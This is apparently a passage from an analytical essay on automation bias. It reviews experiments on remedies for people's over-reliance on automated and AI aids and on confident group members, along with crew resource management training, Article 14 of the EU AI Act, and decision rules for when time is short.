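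In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people who had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow a later one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had tested this as a form of training, using a similar task and 24 participants. Those who experienced some of the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail, but still didn't check everything they needed to.

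Telling people that a system can make errors also has some effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people shortlist job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some participants received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who knew about possible errors checked more and felt they had decided better. Across the experiment, people who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation is weaker evidence that the warning improved the choices, because conscientious people might both check more and choose better.

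People can fail to learn from errors that nobody points out. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues saw whether each of 60 patients recovered, and the outcomes showed that the AI's classification was meaningless. At the end of the first experiment, they still rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. This flaw was harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis in the life-support task, because a physician had to compare recovery rates in four groups (treated and untreated patients under each label) while seeing patients one at a time. An organisation that wants staff to learn from an aid's mistakes should therefore collect and show them those mistakes, which neither the Army nor the Post Office did.

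The drawback is that people may abandon a good aid after seeing it err, as research on algorithm aversion has found. The students in the life-support simulation didn't, perhaps because they could easily check the aid. People who doubt an aid but can't check it can only follow it or ignore it.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Accountability has mixed results, probably because the word covers quite different arrangements. It made no significant difference to the 25 airline pilots described earlier. The hiring participants who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not check more, although Kupfer and her colleagues had expected them to.

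Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) did find that students doing the simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. One difference is that people in the hiring experiment were told they were responsible, which does not mean that anybody would ask them to explain themselves.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it encourages careful thought only under rather narrow conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. Their audience should be well informed and care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. People should also be unable to guess the audience's views, because they tend to supply what they think it wants.

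The same threat of blame can make people more likely to defer to a machine. Suppose a hospital investigates every error that follows an overridden recommendation but excuses errors that follow an accepted one. A doctor who is 60% sure the machine is wrong might still sensibly accept its advice. Accountability would reduce misplaced deference only if the hospital examined both kinds of error with the same care. Examining both takes senior staff time, and it gives doctors a reason to work more slowly.

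### A baseline figure and a traffic light

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a two-part warning on 72 physicians trained in using AI. In the trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, each physician received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

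Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set their expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

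The ratings did not come from ChatGPT alone. According to the plan registered for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's baseline accuracy
- orange if it was at or above the baseline but below 100%
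- green only at 100%

If the baseline were 80%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and produce a red light. A green light required complete confidence from all three models, and the standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even then.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, and the trial's abstract doesn't give separate effects for right and wrong advice. It is therefore not yet clear from the trial whether the warning made physicians better at telling right advice from wrong or just more sceptical. If the six cases counted equally, the two effects must average 7.6 points, but several combinations would fit.

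| Effect on the three cases with right advice | Effect on the three with wrong advice | The warning lowers scores overall if the AI is wrong in fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | never |
| 0 | +15.2 points | never |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | 20% of cases |
| −10 points | +25.2 points | 28% of cases |

The lower rows would be bad news for hospitals, where a useful system should be wrong in far fewer than half of its cases. Breaking down the scores by type of case would show which row is closest to the truth, and the researchers plan to release the data.

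A red light is also weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, a red light means an 89% chance of an error. If only a tenth are wrong, that chance falls to 47%. A physician who learned to distrust red in the first setting would reject a lot of correct advice in the second.

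Planted errors may also make the light look better than it would be in practice. The three raters judged recommendations that people had deliberately spoiled. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material may share the mistake and rate it highly. One of the planned raters was the model that supplied the advice, and it would presumably be bad at spotting its own unplanted errors.

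The score gives the most weight to the leading diagnosis. According to a registry summary from Syfrah (2026), the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, while each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned only 1. A few physicians changing their leading diagnosis could therefore account for much of the difference. The two parts of the warning were also given together, so the trial can't show whether the baseline figure had any effect.

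Even so, this is one of the better results for any remedy, because the researchers assigned the warning at random, the participants were doctors, and the reviewers didn't know who had seen it. In the team's 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians shown planted errors scored about 14 points lower. A gain of 7.6 points would be about half of that, though the two trials used different models and different physicians. The result is also more encouraging than that of Villavicencio and colleagues, who found that displaying a model's uncertainty didn't reliably improve accuracy. Ratings from several models may have separated right answers from wrong ones better than those displays did.

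Supporting citations can increase misplaced deference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, giving 736 responses in each condition. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

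On those figures, a citation helps only if the model is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. The citations may not have caused the whole change, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already persuaded might have judged generously. Still, giving readers a source to check is evidently not a safeguard by itself.

### Keeping a group from following its surest member

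Asking each member for a private estimate before a discussion takes a minute or two and is fairly well supported by evidence. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, found that discussion could improve pairs' estimates by removing very large errors, but only if both people had made their own estimates first. Pairs who went straight into discussion did much worse because they considered a narrower range of answers.

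Private estimates don't help when most people share the same mistake. Koriat's 80 pairs all answered alone before they talked, and discussion still made their answers worse on the questions that misled most people. Private estimates also don't stop a group member from abandoning a good estimate once the boss has spoken, unless somebody reads the estimates aloud.

Leaders are usually advised to speak last so that others don't simply defer to them. Flowers tested a similar approach in 1977 with student teams whose leaders had learned one of two styles. "Closed" leaders announced their preferred solution at the start, while "open" leaders waited until the others had spoken and encouraged them to air every view. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because the leader spoke last or because the leader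 encouraged discussion, and more proposals don't guarantee a better choice. Speaking last does little harm unless the leader really does know best, in which case the group spends time on inferior ideas.

Another approach is to appoint someone to argue against the favoured plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, which matters if the same people then have to carry out the plan. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate. People can easily discount an objection if they know that the speaker had to make it. A manager who already has a real dissenter in the room would probably do better to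 ask that person to speak than to appoint a devil's advocate.

None of these methods identifies the group member who knows most. Bonner and Bolinger (2013), in *Separating the confident from the correct*, tried to help groups do this by instructing members to search for relevant information they already had. Participants first estimated quantities alone and stated their confidence, then estimated again, either alone or in groups, with or without the instruction.

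The instruction shifted influence from the more confident members to the more accurate ones, judging by the models that best fitted the groups' answers. Groups that received the instruction also made better estimates than groups that didn't.

The method probably helped because it replaced a tone of voice with something the others could examine. If a group has to estimate the distance between two cities, its members can't assess "I'm sure it's 500 miles", but they can work out an estimate if someone remembers that the drive took nine hours. The method should work best on questions like this, where most people know something useful but not the answer. It could help less when few people have the relevant knowledge, or when everyone remembers the same misleading fact. It also takes a few minutes of thought, and the experiment didn't put the groups under threat or give them a boss with power over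 their careers.

### Crew resource management

Airlines combine several of these ideas in crew resource management training. It grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop on accidents that crews had caused in working aircraft through poor communication, leadership or decisions. United Airlines began the first comprehensive programme in 1981.

The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines divides the training into three stages. Crews first learn the concepts in a classroom. They then practise in a simulator, often flying a complete trip with a fault that no one person can easily handle, and review a recording of what they did. The airline then repeats the training regularly, because old attitudes return.

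Much of the training covers ordinary habits. Captains learn to brief the crew before a flight and to say that they want to hear about errors. Crews learn to divide the work so that somebody always flies the aircraft while others deal with a fault. Junior members learn to state a concern, give the facts, propose an action and ask for a reply. A captain can dismiss "How's the fuel looking?" more easily than "I'm worried about fuel. We have 15 minutes left. I suggest we land now. Do you agree?"

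There is good evidence that crew resource management training changes what people do in the simulator, and weaker evidence that it does more. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted, but its effect on safety was unclear. O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Many of these studies had no control group, and the people who rated behaviour often knew who had taken the course.

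Accident rates can hardly show whether an airline's training works. Suppose an airline flies 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights, so it expects five in a decade. Even if its training did nothing, there is a 12% chance that it would have two or fewer. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm argued in 1999 that airlines have too few accidents, and their courses differ too much, for a comparison of rates to isolate the effect of training. Accidents have become much rarer since the 1980s, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also improved.

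Hospitals have adopted similar training, and its effect on deaths is easier to measure there because deaths are more common. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. The death rate fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate (17 deaths per 1,000 operations a year, against 15) and both groups ended at 14, so some of the extra improvement may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

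A randomised trial by Nielsen and colleagues (2007) was less favourable. They trained maternity staff at some of 15 hospitals and compared 28,536 deliveries. The rate of bad outcomes for mothers and babies did not differ significantly. Of 11 measures of how staff worked, only the time between deciding on an urgent caesarean and starting it improved, to 21 minutes for trained teams compared with 33 minutes elsewhere. With 11 independent measures, there is a 43% chance that at least one would differ significantly by luck. The trial may also have been too short for new habits to take hold.

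Airlines can reasonably keep the training anyway. It takes a few days of each crew member's time, it plausibly prevents some very serious errors, and no study suggests that it makes flying more dangerous. But the evidence does not support its reputation as a proven cure for deference to captains, and a hospital that copies it should not count on fewer deaths.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, border control and safety equipment. The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the full text.

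The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

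None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, are:

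- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate

The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The standards are still late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

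Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that a duty to make people aware of the bias will achieve much. Suppliers may treat it as a duty to display a notice. The duty should fall at least partly on the organisation using the system, but Article 14 places it on the supplier alone. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, while the organisation has to appoint competent overseers and controls workload, training and what happens to staff who disagree with the system. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator often can't establish what the right decision would have been.

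Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that staff could trust a system too little. A supplier could protect itself by casting doubt on every output, and the employer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the harm when staff reject correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk on purpose, because they would rather tolerate human error than let machines make the decisions.

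The experiments mostly support the objection that prompts and training do little. A permanent prompt to verify made no difference to Skitka's students, and those who had learned about automation bias still followed 43% of wrong instructions. Twenty hours of training in AI did not stop planted errors from misleading physicians. However, Skitka's lesson about the bias seemed to reduce commission errors somewhat, and information about possible system errors led participants in the hiring experiment to check more.

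Teaching people about the machine seems to reduce misplaced deference more than teaching them about their own bias. Knowing that a program misses tumours near the edge of the image helps a user decide which recommendations to doubt, whereas knowing that humans over-rely on computers does not. Article 14 also requires information about the system, in its clause on capacities and limits, and a regulator would get more from enforcing that clause than the one on bias. Laux and Ruschemeier make a compatible proposal. They read the article as demanding measures that actually reduce the bias, and want the coming standards to refer to current research and hold both suppliers and users responsible.

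Others object to relying on overseers at all. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* favours Ben Green's proposal that institutions justify and evaluate a system, and submit it to democratic review, before anyone uses it. Green's proposal would have helped more in the Horizon case than any warning to sub-postmasters, who already doubted the system but lacked the power to act on their doubts. It wouldn't replace human overseers, though, because a system that passes review will still be wrong in some individual cases.

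### When there are only seconds to decide

Private estimates, appointed dissenters, forced pauses and searches for relevant knowledge all need time that a pilot near a stall or a missile crew doesn't have. They have to rely on preparation done beforehand and on displays they can read at a glance.

There is direct evidence that a live indication of the aid's confidence helps under time pressure: it reduced stalls among the pilots McGuirl and Sarter tested on simulated icy approaches. The traffic light in the physicians' trial would be just as quick to read, but those physicians had about 12 minutes for each case, so the trial doesn't show that it helps when time is short. Practice with an aid's failures should also help under time pressure because people learn from it beforehand, but the experiments that support it gave people time to open the readings.

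Organisations can also decide in advance how staff should respond to a given reading. Many airlines tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or out of line with the runway at a set height, so the first officer does not have to assess the captain's judgement. However, the Flight Safety Foundation has reported that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that break these rules. Following the rules every time would use more fuel and cause delays, and abandoning a landing has its own dangers, so pilots who have often landed safely from a poor approach see little reason to obey.

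Sometimes the best rule is to defer to the machine. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system on a Russian airliner gave an instruction to climb, while the air traffic controller told the pilots to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, following their own system's instruction, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions and a controller may not know what those instructions are. A crew can't work out which source to trust in the seconds available, so someone has to compare the two sources' records beforehand and decide which one crews should follow.
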